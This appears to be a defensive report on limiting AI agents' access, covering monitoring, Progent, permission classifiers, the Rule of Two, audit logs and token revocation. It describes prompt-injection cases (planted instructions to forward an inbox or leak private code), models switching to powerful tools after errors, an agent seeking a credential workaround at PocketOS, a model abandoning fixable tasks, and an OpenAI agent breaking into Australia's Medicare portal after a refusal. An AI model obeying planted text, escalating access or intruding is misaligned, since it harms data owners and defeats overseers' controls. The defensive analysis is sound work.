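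*From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines can lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists, because that behaviour gradually becomes the norm. If someone hijacked the reporting agent and had it copy the staff directory every night, a 30-day baseline that updates automatically would treat the copying as routine after a month.

Some agents, such as a sub-agent that exists for ten minutes, are gone before a baseline can form. A rule like Hopper's, which ignores single-step logins by new users, would ignore nearly everything such a sub-agent did. Fernhill could compare it with earlier sub-agents that the same parent started for the same kind of task, but only if the log records the parent and the task.

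When many copies of an agent share one identity, their combined activity can hide a change in one copy. Suppose 20 copies of the support agent share an account, and each reads about 100 customer records a day with a standard deviation of 10. If someone hijacks one copy and it reads 60 extra records in a day, that copy is six standard deviations above its average. The account's total averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 45 if the copies vary independently, so the same 60 records raise it by only 1.3 standard deviations. To detect the change, a monitoring system would need logs that label each copy separately.

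Behaviour may not reveal which activity comes from an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* compares an agent with an ordinary script that runs the same commands and makes the same pattern of connections. Rules based only on behaviour must flag both or neither. The paper's detector separates them by checking whether the program connects to a language-model service and has started a command shell. An agent normally does what its user asked with the user's own rights, so the paper argues that the important question is whether anyone authorised the tool, which can't be determined from behaviour.

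Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, favoured anomaly detection as the most practical way to catch previously unseen threats. But they warned that its record in computer security is mixed, that hand-written signatures of known attacks have historically worked better, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal activity.

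An agent's reach is steadier to monitor than its behaviour. It changes when a permission, a credential or a connection to another identity changes, but not when the agent gets a new request or a new model. Fernhill could set an alert for every new "may act as" edge that starts from an agent, without needing a baseline. This alert would have caught the scheduling agent on the day it received the invoice bot's key, before there was any behaviour to analyse, if the access graph included the file where the key was stored.

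## Narrowing access to what a task needs

The easiest access to remove at Fernhill is the scheduling agent's key to the invoice bot's account, which the agent hasn't used in 90 days. Removing the key reduces the number of resources the agent can reach from seven to four, leaving the delivery calendar and the build runner's three. The developer reaches everything through the agent, so the developer's total also drops from seven to four, with no change to the developer's own permissions.

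| Measure | Before the cut | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources the scheduling agent reaches | 7 | 4 |
| Resources the developer reaches | 7 | 4 |
| Identity-resource pairs in the whole graph | 38 | 32 |
| Identities that can reach supplier payments | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| The scheduling agent's betweenness | 9 | 5 |
| Its data score on Parisel's formula, from its reach | 1 | 0.25 |

The inventory lists starting the invoice run as one of the agent's purposes, so the operations manager should first confirm that the run starts without the key. Since a tool server may have kept a copy of the key, Fernhill should also give the invoice bot a new key and cancel the old one.

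The agent uses the build runner's key every night to start a build, so Fernhill can't simply delete the key. If Fernhill replaced it with permission to start that one job, the agent could start the build but otherwise reach only the calendar. The build would still run, using the build runner's own access.

Both cuts work because the scheduling agent's job hardly changes. The support agent's job changes with every request, so almost any permission Fernhill permanently removed would be needed for some later request. An agent like that needs its access narrowed for each task and widened again for the next.

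### Five places to narrow

When Maya asks whether order 5512 has shipped, Fernhill could limit the support agent at five levels:

| Level | A narrow version for Maya's question |
|---|---|
| Tools shown | The model sees the order-lookup tool and no others |
| Calls allowed | A separate program accepts order lookups and rejects everything else |
| Arguments | The order number must be 5512 |
| Data returned | The order system returns the delivery status without the customer's name and address |
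| Delegation | A second agent that helps may read only the same order |

Limiting the tools shown is the weakest of these by itself, since a hidden tool doesn't change what the agent's token permits. It does reduce the model's opportunities to choose badly. A system called AgenTRIM restricts the tools that an agent sees at each step, according to Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*

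Limits on calls can also apply to skills, the packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. *SkillScope* (2026) presents a program that looks for and constrains actions in a skill that go beyond the user's current task. It confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills (about 10%). With the constraints in place, 89% fewer out-of-task actions ran, and the paper reports that legitimate tasks still finished.

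The arguments in a tool call determine what data an agent sends as well as what it requests. An agent booking a courier, for example, might include the customer's whole order history in the request. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that removes unnecessary private data from such calls. Its test used 90 scenarios and scripted imitations of four models, so it doesn't show how much unnecessary data real agents send.

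For delegation, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets an access limit for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive only access within that limit. The software fixes the limit before the agent reads any text from the repository it will work on. An issue planted there therefore can't influence the limit, although it might still influence how the agent uses the access it has.

### Progent: rules for each call

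Nobody could write these limits by hand for 200 support requests a day. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them and a conventional program enforce them. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, often only with certain arguments. The program checks each of the agent's tool calls against the rules before it runs and blocks any call that no rule allows.

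In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules permit only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs three more tools to do this, so the model proposes wider rules. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes narrower rules that allow messages only to that name. The agent then reads the recent mail, which includes a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

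The policy-writing model may fall for the planted text and propose a rule that allows forwarding. Progent guards against this with a solver, much as Zelkova compares two cloud policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The forwarding rule would be an expansion, and so was the legitimate request for three more tools. The solver can't determine whether an expansion is good or bad, but it ensures that none happens without approval.

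The researchers tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions, using GPT-4o both as the agent and as the writer of the rules:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking, chat, travel and office tasks) | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB (ten kinds of agent) | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Task completion stayed close to the unprotected agent's in both tests. With other models as the agent, it was unchanged or slightly lower.

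In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore support the rules the model writes but provide little evidence about the approval step. Most of the benefit came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote before it saw any outside text. Those rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the reviewer was working on an experiment and had no queue of other requests to approve.

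Attack success rates also don't measure needless access. In the AgentDojo tests, Progent allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the agent kept read access it didn't need, which the figures don't count. The tests do show the value of limiting the arguments an agent can pass to a tool. An earlier defence stopped fewer attacks and blocked more useful work because it could only allow or block whole tools for each task.

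Most of the attacks that got through on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent checks only tool calls, so it can't stop planted text from changing what an agent tells its user, and that hand-written rules are easy to get wrong. Shi and colleagues accept the first objection and add that the version of Progent that needs no change to the agent's code can't control tools built into the agent. This could be a large gap for a coding agent with a built-in command line.

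### Choosing permissions before the task

Progent adjusts its rules as the agent works. Another approach settles the permissions first and issues credentials for those alone.

MiniScope narrows access to the OAuth scopes a task needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope first works out which scopes contain which others. It then uses an integer program, a calculation that either includes or excludes each scope, to pick a set according to assigned costs.

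The costs are needed because containment alone often doesn't determine which OAuth scope is the lesser privilege. If Maya's question needs "orders.read", that scope is clearly better than one that also allows changing orders. But the agent might also be able to find the answer in the courier's emails, with "mail.read". Neither scope contains the other, so neither is the lesser privilege until somebody decides how much worse it is to expose mail than orders. Two sets of scopes might even tie, and the paper notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether the best set is unique.

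*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how well software can predict which permissions a task needs from its written description. The software takes the description and the department that issued the task, then selects from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing people outside the company. An agent gets a permission only if the department's maximum set of permissions includes it and a trained classifier predicts that the task needs it. The system that issues credentials withholds the rest before the agent starts, so someone who later hijacks the agent can misuse only the permissions it was granted.

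The classifier was trained on 500 example tasks at an invented company with six departments and tested on another 100. Each of the 15 permissions was worth one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31 points. Compared with granting every permission, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

That percentage is hard to interpret because a program that refused everything would score 100%. The surplus is more informative. After both steps, the average task had 4.85 points of access, of which only about 0.53 were unnecessary. However, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The classifier caused most of these failures, and the department ceilings added two.

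No agent carried out any of the tasks, so this tests only predictions. The permissions were also coarse. A single permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the classifier's surplus by risk, because it covers both harmless and sensitive tables. At Fernhill, the same fault would be a permission to read "staff data" that covered both the directory and the payroll. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions would now help more than a better classifier, which seems right.

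The classifier also has a security weakness. It treats the task description as accurate, so anyone who can alter the description can obtain more access. The department ceiling still applies, but it removes much less access than the classifier does.

### When agents choose for themselves

Even when an agent's access is closely matched to its task, it usually has some choice of tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose the less powerful ones. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three much more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task alone. For example, an agent correcting a student's enrolment could submit a normal form or write directly to the database.

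The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a maintenance outage, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work. An agent fails the test if it uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest failure rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it picked one in 13 scenarios after one failed attempt and in 35 after two.

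These rates depend heavily on the tool errors. In a later test without them, two Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. The original figures therefore describe how agents react when ordinary tools fail, rather than how often they overreach in normal use. The researchers also discarded any scenario in which it was debatable which tool had more privilege, so the figures cover only clear cases.

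General safety training didn't reliably improve how models chose tools for honest requests. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing. On tool choice, where lower is better, one model improved slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, while the other got worse, from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training aimed at tool choice worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. The training scenarios were new but followed the same pattern as the test, with ordinary tools that failed once and then worked. Some of the improvement may come from learning to retry, which would help less if a tool stayed broken.

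An instruction to use the least powerful tool also helped, but less so as errors accumulated. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested an even simpler method, which was to tell the model how powerful each tool is. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to every tool description and ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. The first four columns of figures show the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool too early. The last two show the share it completed without using a powerful tool.

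| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed safely, no guidance | Completed safely, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
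| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Labels with irrelevant information, the tool's response time, did not reduce the early use of powerful tools on any model, and on DeepSeek they increased it by 12 points. So the reduction came from the information about privilege, not from the extra text.

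But labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. When asked to publish an article, Qwen3.5 without guidance tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once before using the same powerful tool, which no longer counted as early use. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool successfully. With DeepSeek, labels cut early use by 12.9 points, but the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any stage rose from 62.9% to 71.3%.

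The last two columns are therefore the better guide, and their results are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never overreached, but without guidance it completed only 19.9% of scenarios by any means. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is a good habit when a task could destroy data, but it leaves a task like correcting an enrolment undone when one retry would have worked. Llama got worse with labels because it often called tools that didn't exist.

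The repeat also shows that such rates are unstable. Llama failed in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in this one, and DeepSeek in 31.8% and 18.6%. The scenarios were identical, but the order of the tools and the way the models were run differed. A company shouldn't rely on a published rate for the model it uses. It also can't treat labels or instructions as a limit, because the model can ignore them.

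### Forbidding combinations

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts which kinds of access an agent may have together. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes text from untrusted sources
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, if it needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive data or systems, and either change records or send information outside the company. This rule builds on the "lethal trifecta", but its third condition is broader because it includes changing a record even if no information leaves the company.

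Fernhill's support agent has all three properties. It reads customers' mail, looks up their records and sends replies. It has to accept mail from untrusted senders to do support, and it needs to see orders to answer most questions, so the practical choice is to restrict how it sends replies. The agent could draft replies for Maya to send, or send them itself only to the address on the order.

The rule is easy to apply in theory and directly addresses the attack on the GitHub assistant, but it does little to prevent agents' mistakes. An agent that reads nothing from strangers may still have access to a production database and the power to delete it. Neither account of the PocketOS deletion mentions planted text. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and should supplement least privilege.

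Noyan tested three rules of a similar kind. One removes an agent's ability to make web requests if it can also read the database, another removes external email in the same circumstances, and the third removes web requests if the agent can read uploaded files. The first two exempt departments whose written policy allows the combination. When the classifier had already chosen the permissions, the rules changed nothing, because no forbidden pair was left. Their purpose is to limit the damage if someone gets around the classifier, so the study also applied them directly to the department ceilings:

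| Department | Risk-weighted access removed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal | 0% | 0 of 270 |

This is a poor trade-off, since 56 of the 57 blocked tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair and lost it because the department held the other. Leaving both permissions in place and refusing the second only when the agent tries to use it should avoid nearly all of these refusals. Noyan recommends that design but hasn't tested it. A company that adopts the Rule of Two also has to decide whether to count what an agent could do or what it has done so far in the session.

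### Elastic least privilege

A fixed combination rule is the outer limit in elastic least privilege, the scheme from which Parkinson and colleagues take their measure of authority-time. An agent starts with little access and borrows more as it works. A separate program issues every credential and charges for it by the minute. The example is the programmer's coding assistant again, with 50 repositories:

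| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has | Reading issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most the owner lets it borrow | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories; opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | Access it can never have, whatever it can afford | Deletion, administrative changes, and all three Rule of Two properties together |
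| Lease | A time limit on each loan | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | The allowance that loans use up | 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

The cost per minute of everything the agent has borrowed is

*ρ* = *s* × Σ *hw*,

summed over the loans. The weights *w* are those of authority-time (reading 1, writing 3, administering 9). The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If the session already has a share *φ* of the properties in the nearest one, then

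*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*).

With one of the three Rule of Two properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, and the issuing program refuses the request. Finally, *h* increases with repeated requests. It is 1 for a first request, and each earlier request adds at most 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes.

In the worked example, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in a public repository. The session already has one property, because strangers can write public issues. The assistant borrows read access to the code for six minutes to find the fault, at 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units. It then also borrows write access. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so *s* rises to 3 for both loans. The recent request for read access also raises *h* for the new loan to about 1.22. The combined rate is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3),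 or about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later, the assistant pushes its fix and returns both permissions, having used 93 units in total.

If the assistant had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units, at 12 a minute. This comparison makes the careful plan look a little better than it should, because it combines two savings. Borrowing both permissions at once but returning them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units. So returning the access promptly saves 96 of the 147 units, and reading before writing saves the other 51.

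In the second example, an attacker plants an issue containing instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant borrows read access to one private repository a minute, and the rising multipliers increase its budget use from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. When it tries to open a public pull request, the ceiling blocks it because the session has now touched both untrusted text and private data. The remaining budget does not cover a ninth repository. The owner then gets a single request for 22 private repositories in the middle of an issue summary, which should look odd. The budget runs out shortly afterwards, and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories it had borrowed.

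Both examples come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the mechanism visible. They present the system as a proposal with a list of open questions, and nobody has built it.

The scheme does provably limit exposure. Over any period, the agent's authority-time (weight multiplied by minutes held) can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any extra the owner approves. Starting from a full budget, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900. That could cover write access to five repositories for the whole hour if *s* and *h* stayed at 1.

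This limits exposure but not harm. In the simulated attack, the assistant had access to private code for 11 to 18 minutes, which was ample time to read all of it, and only the ceiling kept the code from leaving.

The scheme has other drawbacks. A hijacked agent can spend the whole budget and leave none for real work. The prices may reveal which resources are sensitive. Moving code from a private repository to a public one, which programmers often do for good reasons, would need a special exception.

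It is also unclear how much the prices themselves would achieve, because a model has no inherent reason to save its budget. The nearest evidence is the October test of tool labels, in which models saw a fixed cost for each tool but no budget was enforced. Most of them delayed using powerful tools more than they avoided using them. An enforced budget might have a stronger effect, but this is untested.

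### The useful work that narrow limits block

The main objection to all of these methods is that an agent with too little access can't do its job. Noyan's figures are the clearest measure of this problem because they show how refusals and surplus access (the average number of needless risk points per task) trade off as the classifier becomes more willing to grant permissions. The study also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, as the classifier.

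| Setting | Trained classifier: surplus | Tasks missing a permission | Claude Haiku 4.5: surplus | Tasks missing a permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| Recommended | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| Permissive | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need, while keeping its grants precise. No setting did both. At Fernhill, which gets 200 support requests a day, the trained classifier's recommended setting would leave 42 requests without a permission they need. Claude Haiku's most permissive setting would reduce that to 20, but it would give the average task unneeded access amounting to almost one permission of the highest risk.

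The objection is serious for any system that predicts permissions once and never revises them, but weaker for Progent, where the agent can ask for more. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 21%, because it counts changes rather than tasks. If a task involved five changes, each with an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, about 27% of tasks would need at least one approval. When the agent asks for more access instead of being refused, a person has to stop and review the request, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

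The harm from a wrong refusal also depends on what the agent does next. When an ordinary tool failed, the models in the tool-choice tests often switched to a more powerful one. Those failures were deliberately unrelated to permissions, so the tests don't show whether a refusal has the same effect. At PocketOS, though, the trouble began when the agent ran into a credential problem and looked for a way around it. If Fernhill narrows the scheduling agent's access but leaves the backup account's key in a file the agent can read, a refusal could lead the agent to use that key, which is the broadest credential in the company.

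## Auditing use and removing excess access

Suppose Fernhill's order system refuses a request from the scheduling agent and, a minute later, accepts the same request from the backup account. Many logs don't record which agent used an account, and without that information an auditor can't tell that the scheduling agent made both requests.

### What a record must contain

Suppose a customer complains that somebody changed her delivery address on 3 December. Maya had asked the support agent about that customer at 10:12, and the support agent had passed part of the work to the records agent. The log entry for the change depends on how Fernhill grants access:

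| Field | Agents have their own identities | Agents borrow Maya's login | Agents share a service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:07 | 10:14:07 | 10:14:07 |
| Agent and version | Records agent, version 14 | Missing | Missing |
| Instructing user | Maya | Maya | Missing |
| Delegation chain | Maya → support agent → records agent | Missing | Missing |
| Grant | Maya's consent at 10:12, OAuth scope "customers" | Maya's role as a clerk | The account's permanent role |
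| Token | Number 7f3a, expires 10:22 | Maya's session | The account's key, never expires |
| Tool call | Update address | Missing | Missing |
| Resource | Customer record 2207 | Customer record 2207 | Customer record 2207 |
| Decision | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The first version shows that the database should have refused the change, because Maya and the records agent may both edit customer records, but the support agent between them may only read them. With the borrowed login, the entry looks like a clerk's ordinary work, and with the shared account, it doesn't name a person.

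The version number should cover the agent's model, instructions and tools, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. The decision field should identify the rule that allowed or refused the request and anyone who approved it. The log should also include refusals, because a refusal followed by success through another route is a sign that an agent is working around a limit.

No single system records all of this. The agent's software records the tool call, the authorisation server the grant, and the database the decision. Token exchange also replaces the token at each step, so the token numbers in different logs won't match. Fernhill can link these records by giving Maya's request a task number and passing it along with every call.

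The log should contain the token's number but never the token itself, because anyone who can read a token in the log can use it. The log should also be stored where the agent can't alter it, because an agent might delete records if asked. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that deletes firewall logs on request.

Surapani and colleagues set three conditions: a person should be able to trace each consequential action to whoever authorised it, check that it stayed within the authority delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three.

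### What official catalogues require

*SP 800-53*, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, requires a log entry to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identities associated with it. The entry from the shared account could arguably meet this requirement because it names an identity. The general rule on log contents doesn't separately require the instructing user, the delegation chain or the grant. Other controls require organisations to review accounts, privileges and logs at intervals they choose.

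NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of controls, with supplementary guidance, that tailor a standard baseline. The planned overlays include one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems.

NIST's two proposed control overlays for AI agents do not exist yet. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) still lists both as proposed use cases, and its only outline, from January 2026, covers predictive AI. NIST renamed the project in October because an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, each organisation has to decide how the general controls apply to its agents.

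### A review, step by step

The review starts by comparing what each identity holds, what it can reach and what it has used. After Fernhill removes the scheduling agent's key to the invoice bot, three identities look like this:

| Identity | Resources held | Resources reached | Resources used in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting agent | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Scheduling agent | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Backup account | 12 | 12 | 12 |

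The scheduling agent can access more than its own permissions allow because it still has the build runner's key. The reporting agent hasn't used its access to the code or the staff directory. The table shows no difference in any column for the backup account, but the account's owner should still confirm that it needs everything it reads.

Next, Fernhill asks the owner about each difference, such as which task needs the staff directory and when that task last ran. An owner asked only whether the agent still needs its access is more likely to say yes without checking. Suppose the owner replies that the directory was for a headcount report the company has dropped, while the code is for a yearly report on software licences. The agent then loses access to the directory but keeps access to the code.

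Fernhill should first disable the permission for a trial period, in a way that it can reverse within minutes. The trial has to last long enough for any forgotten task to come due. A 30-day trial would miss a quarterly task about two-thirds of the time, so it helps to run the agent's known tasks on the first day instead of waiting for them. If an account exists for emergencies, Fernhill needs to test the change with an emergency drill.

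Someone has to watch for failures during the trial, and an agent's failures can be hard to see. A conventional program that loses a permission usually stops with an error. An agent might instead find staff names in old emails, or write the report without the headcount and not mention the omission. Fernhill should therefore read some of the finished reports, as well as checking for refused requests and whether the agent has started using other credentials.

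If nothing fails, Fernhill deletes the permission and records who decided and why, so that nobody restores it by habit. If something does fail, it restores the narrowest permission that fixes the task. It recalculates reach in either case. Removing the directory should reduce the number of identity-resource pairs from 32 to 31. If the total stays at 32, the reporting agent has another route to the directory.

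### What IAM Access Analyzer reports

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer automates part of an access audit. It can list resources that someone outside the organisation can use, and internal identities that can reach resources the customer has marked as important. It also lists roles, passwords and keys that nobody has used in a chosen period (90 days by default), and permissions that active identities have not used.

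Access Analyzer finds outside access by analysing policies, so its findings include access that nobody has used yet. Its findings about unused access depend on activity records and have larger gaps. Suppose Fernhill's build runner has a role on AWS, and the scheduling agent has a copy of the runner's key. Access Analyzer would count the agent's nightly activity as the build runner's, so the runner would look busy and the agent would not appear in the report.

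Access Analyzer's unused-access findings also cover operations more than individual resources. If a role can read 100 storage folders but reads only one, its read permission counts as used, and the other 99 folders aren't flagged as excess. The tool doesn't cover GitHub tokens or files on a laptop, and it can't show whether an agent needed the access it used. A clean report is useful evidence about AWS policies, but it doesn't replace the inventory or the conversation with the owner.

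### When to review

Excess access that appears at a random time lasts about 45 days on average under quarterly reviews and six months under yearly ones. At 15 minutes per identity, quarterly reviews at a company with 10,000 identities would take 10,000 hours a year, or five to six full-time staff. Reviewing the 500 identities with the broadest access every quarter and the rest once a year would take about 2,900 hours.

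Some events shouldn't wait for the calendar:

- A new tool can add routes to other systems. It can also complete a dangerous combination, for example by letting an agent that reads private data send mail.
- After a change of model, the last 90 days of activity describe a model that the company no longer runs.
- When an owner leaves or changes jobs, nobody may be able to say what the agent is for. Any personal tokens the owner gave it may also keep working.

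A breach at a supplier that holds any of the agent's credentials is another reason to review at once, as Drift's customers discovered.

### Replacing keys on a schedule

Reviews miss things, such as a copy of a key in a forgotten file. Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, makes those copies useless. According to ITPro, 92% of organisations in the 2026 SANS survey don't rotate credentials on a 90-day cycle. The survey also found that 59% replace fewer than half each quarter and 15% don't know how many they replace. If these figures all come from the same question, about 18% replace more than half but not all, and only 8% replace everything. No safeguard for agents, such as approvals or audit trails, was in use at more than 40% of organisations. ITPro's article gives neither the sample size nor the sponsor, so the broad pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

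The survey by Delinea, which sells alternatives to permanent keys, suggests why companies keep them. Help Net Security reports that 74% of respondents considered standing access necessary to keep services running, and 59% said they had no workable alternative.

There is less evidence on ownerless accounts. The Aembit-sponsored survey covered who was responsible when an agent did something unwanted, but it didn't measure how many accounts have no owner.

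Rotating keys on a schedule is a slow defence against theft. On a 90-day cycle, a stolen key works for 45 days on average. The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days, and a 90-day rotation has about a one in nine chance of interrupting use that lasts ten days. Rotation also doesn't stop an agent that can read the new key from the same file as the old one.

Key rotation may be more valuable for finding unknown users. Fernhill could give the build runner a new key, leave the old one working for a week, and log every use of it. Anything still using the old key is missing from the inventory or has an incomplete entry, and Fernhill finds out before anything breaks.

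### How long access survives revocation

Withdrawing access doesn't always stop an agent immediately. If Fernhill withdraws the support agent's access at 14:00, the authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent, but the order system checks each token's signature and expiry time without contacting that server. It will therefore accept a ten-minute token issued at 13:59 until 14:09.

The order system could check every token with the authorisation server, but services often cache the results for a few minutes to save time. With continuous access evaluation, the identity provider notifies services of events such as an administrator disabling an account, and the services reject that account's tokens before they expire. Microsoft warns that its notifications can take up to 15 minutes, which is longer than Fernhill's tokens last. The method helps most with tokens that would otherwise work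 for hours.

Sub-agents can extend the delay. If the support agent exchanges its token at 14:08 and the authorisation server doesn't check whether the original grant still exists, a sub-agent receives a new token that works until 14:18. Another exchange could add almost ten more minutes. The token-exchange standard leaves it to the implementer to pass revocations along to new tokens. Fernhill's server should check the original grant at every exchange and never issue a token that expires later than the one it replaces.

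Some work also continues without the agent. A build the scheduling agent has started runs under the build runner's access, and a delivery it has booked is already in the courier's queue. Fernhill has to cancel these separately, which is much easier if the log connects them to a task number.

The delay is simple to test. Fernhill creates a harmless dummy order and has a test agent read it every second through each available route. It then revokes the agent's access and notes the last successful read. It should revoke just after the server issues a token, because revoking at a random moment would understate the worst case by half on average. The results might look like this:

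| Route | Last successful read after revocation | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 9 minutes 58 seconds | The order system accepts the token until it expires |
| Through a sub-agent | 19 minutes 40 seconds | The sub-agent exchanged the token just before it expired |
| Through a tool server | Still working after 24 hours | The server has its own key, which nobody cancelled |

The most an agent can do in that time is roughly its request rate multiplied by the delay. At two requests a second, an agent could read 1,200 customer records in ten minutes, which would take a copy of the support agent 12 days at its normal rate of 100 a day. A limit of one request every five seconds would reduce the total to 120 records.

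A rate limit wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request. For actions like that, the service should check with the authorisation server every time, or delay the request long enough for someone to cancel it, as Railway now does with deletions.

### The Medicare portal

An intrusion in Australia shows how long unauthorised access can go unnoticed even when records of it exist. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. After another government body refused it some data, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the intrusion to early on 19 June, Australian time, in a timeline based on emails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

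| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |

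According to OpenAI's email, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or credentials.

Since the agent used no account, a review of accounts and permissions would have found nothing to remove. The portal's own logs could have recorded the time and source of each request and, if they were detailed enough, the instructions it contained. A routine check for unexpected files might have found the test file. But because the agent visited anonymously, the logs couldn't have shown which model was acting, what task it had, or that another agency had just refused it.

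OpenAI's logs could show all of that and the replies the agent received, but not everything the agent's instructions had done on the server or whether anyone else had exploited the same flaw. An investigator therefore needs both sets of logs. Services Australia was still searching its logs on 18 September to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had reported.

The portal's operators apparently did not notice the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) describes an earlier national audit that rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing significant cyber incidents only "partly effective".

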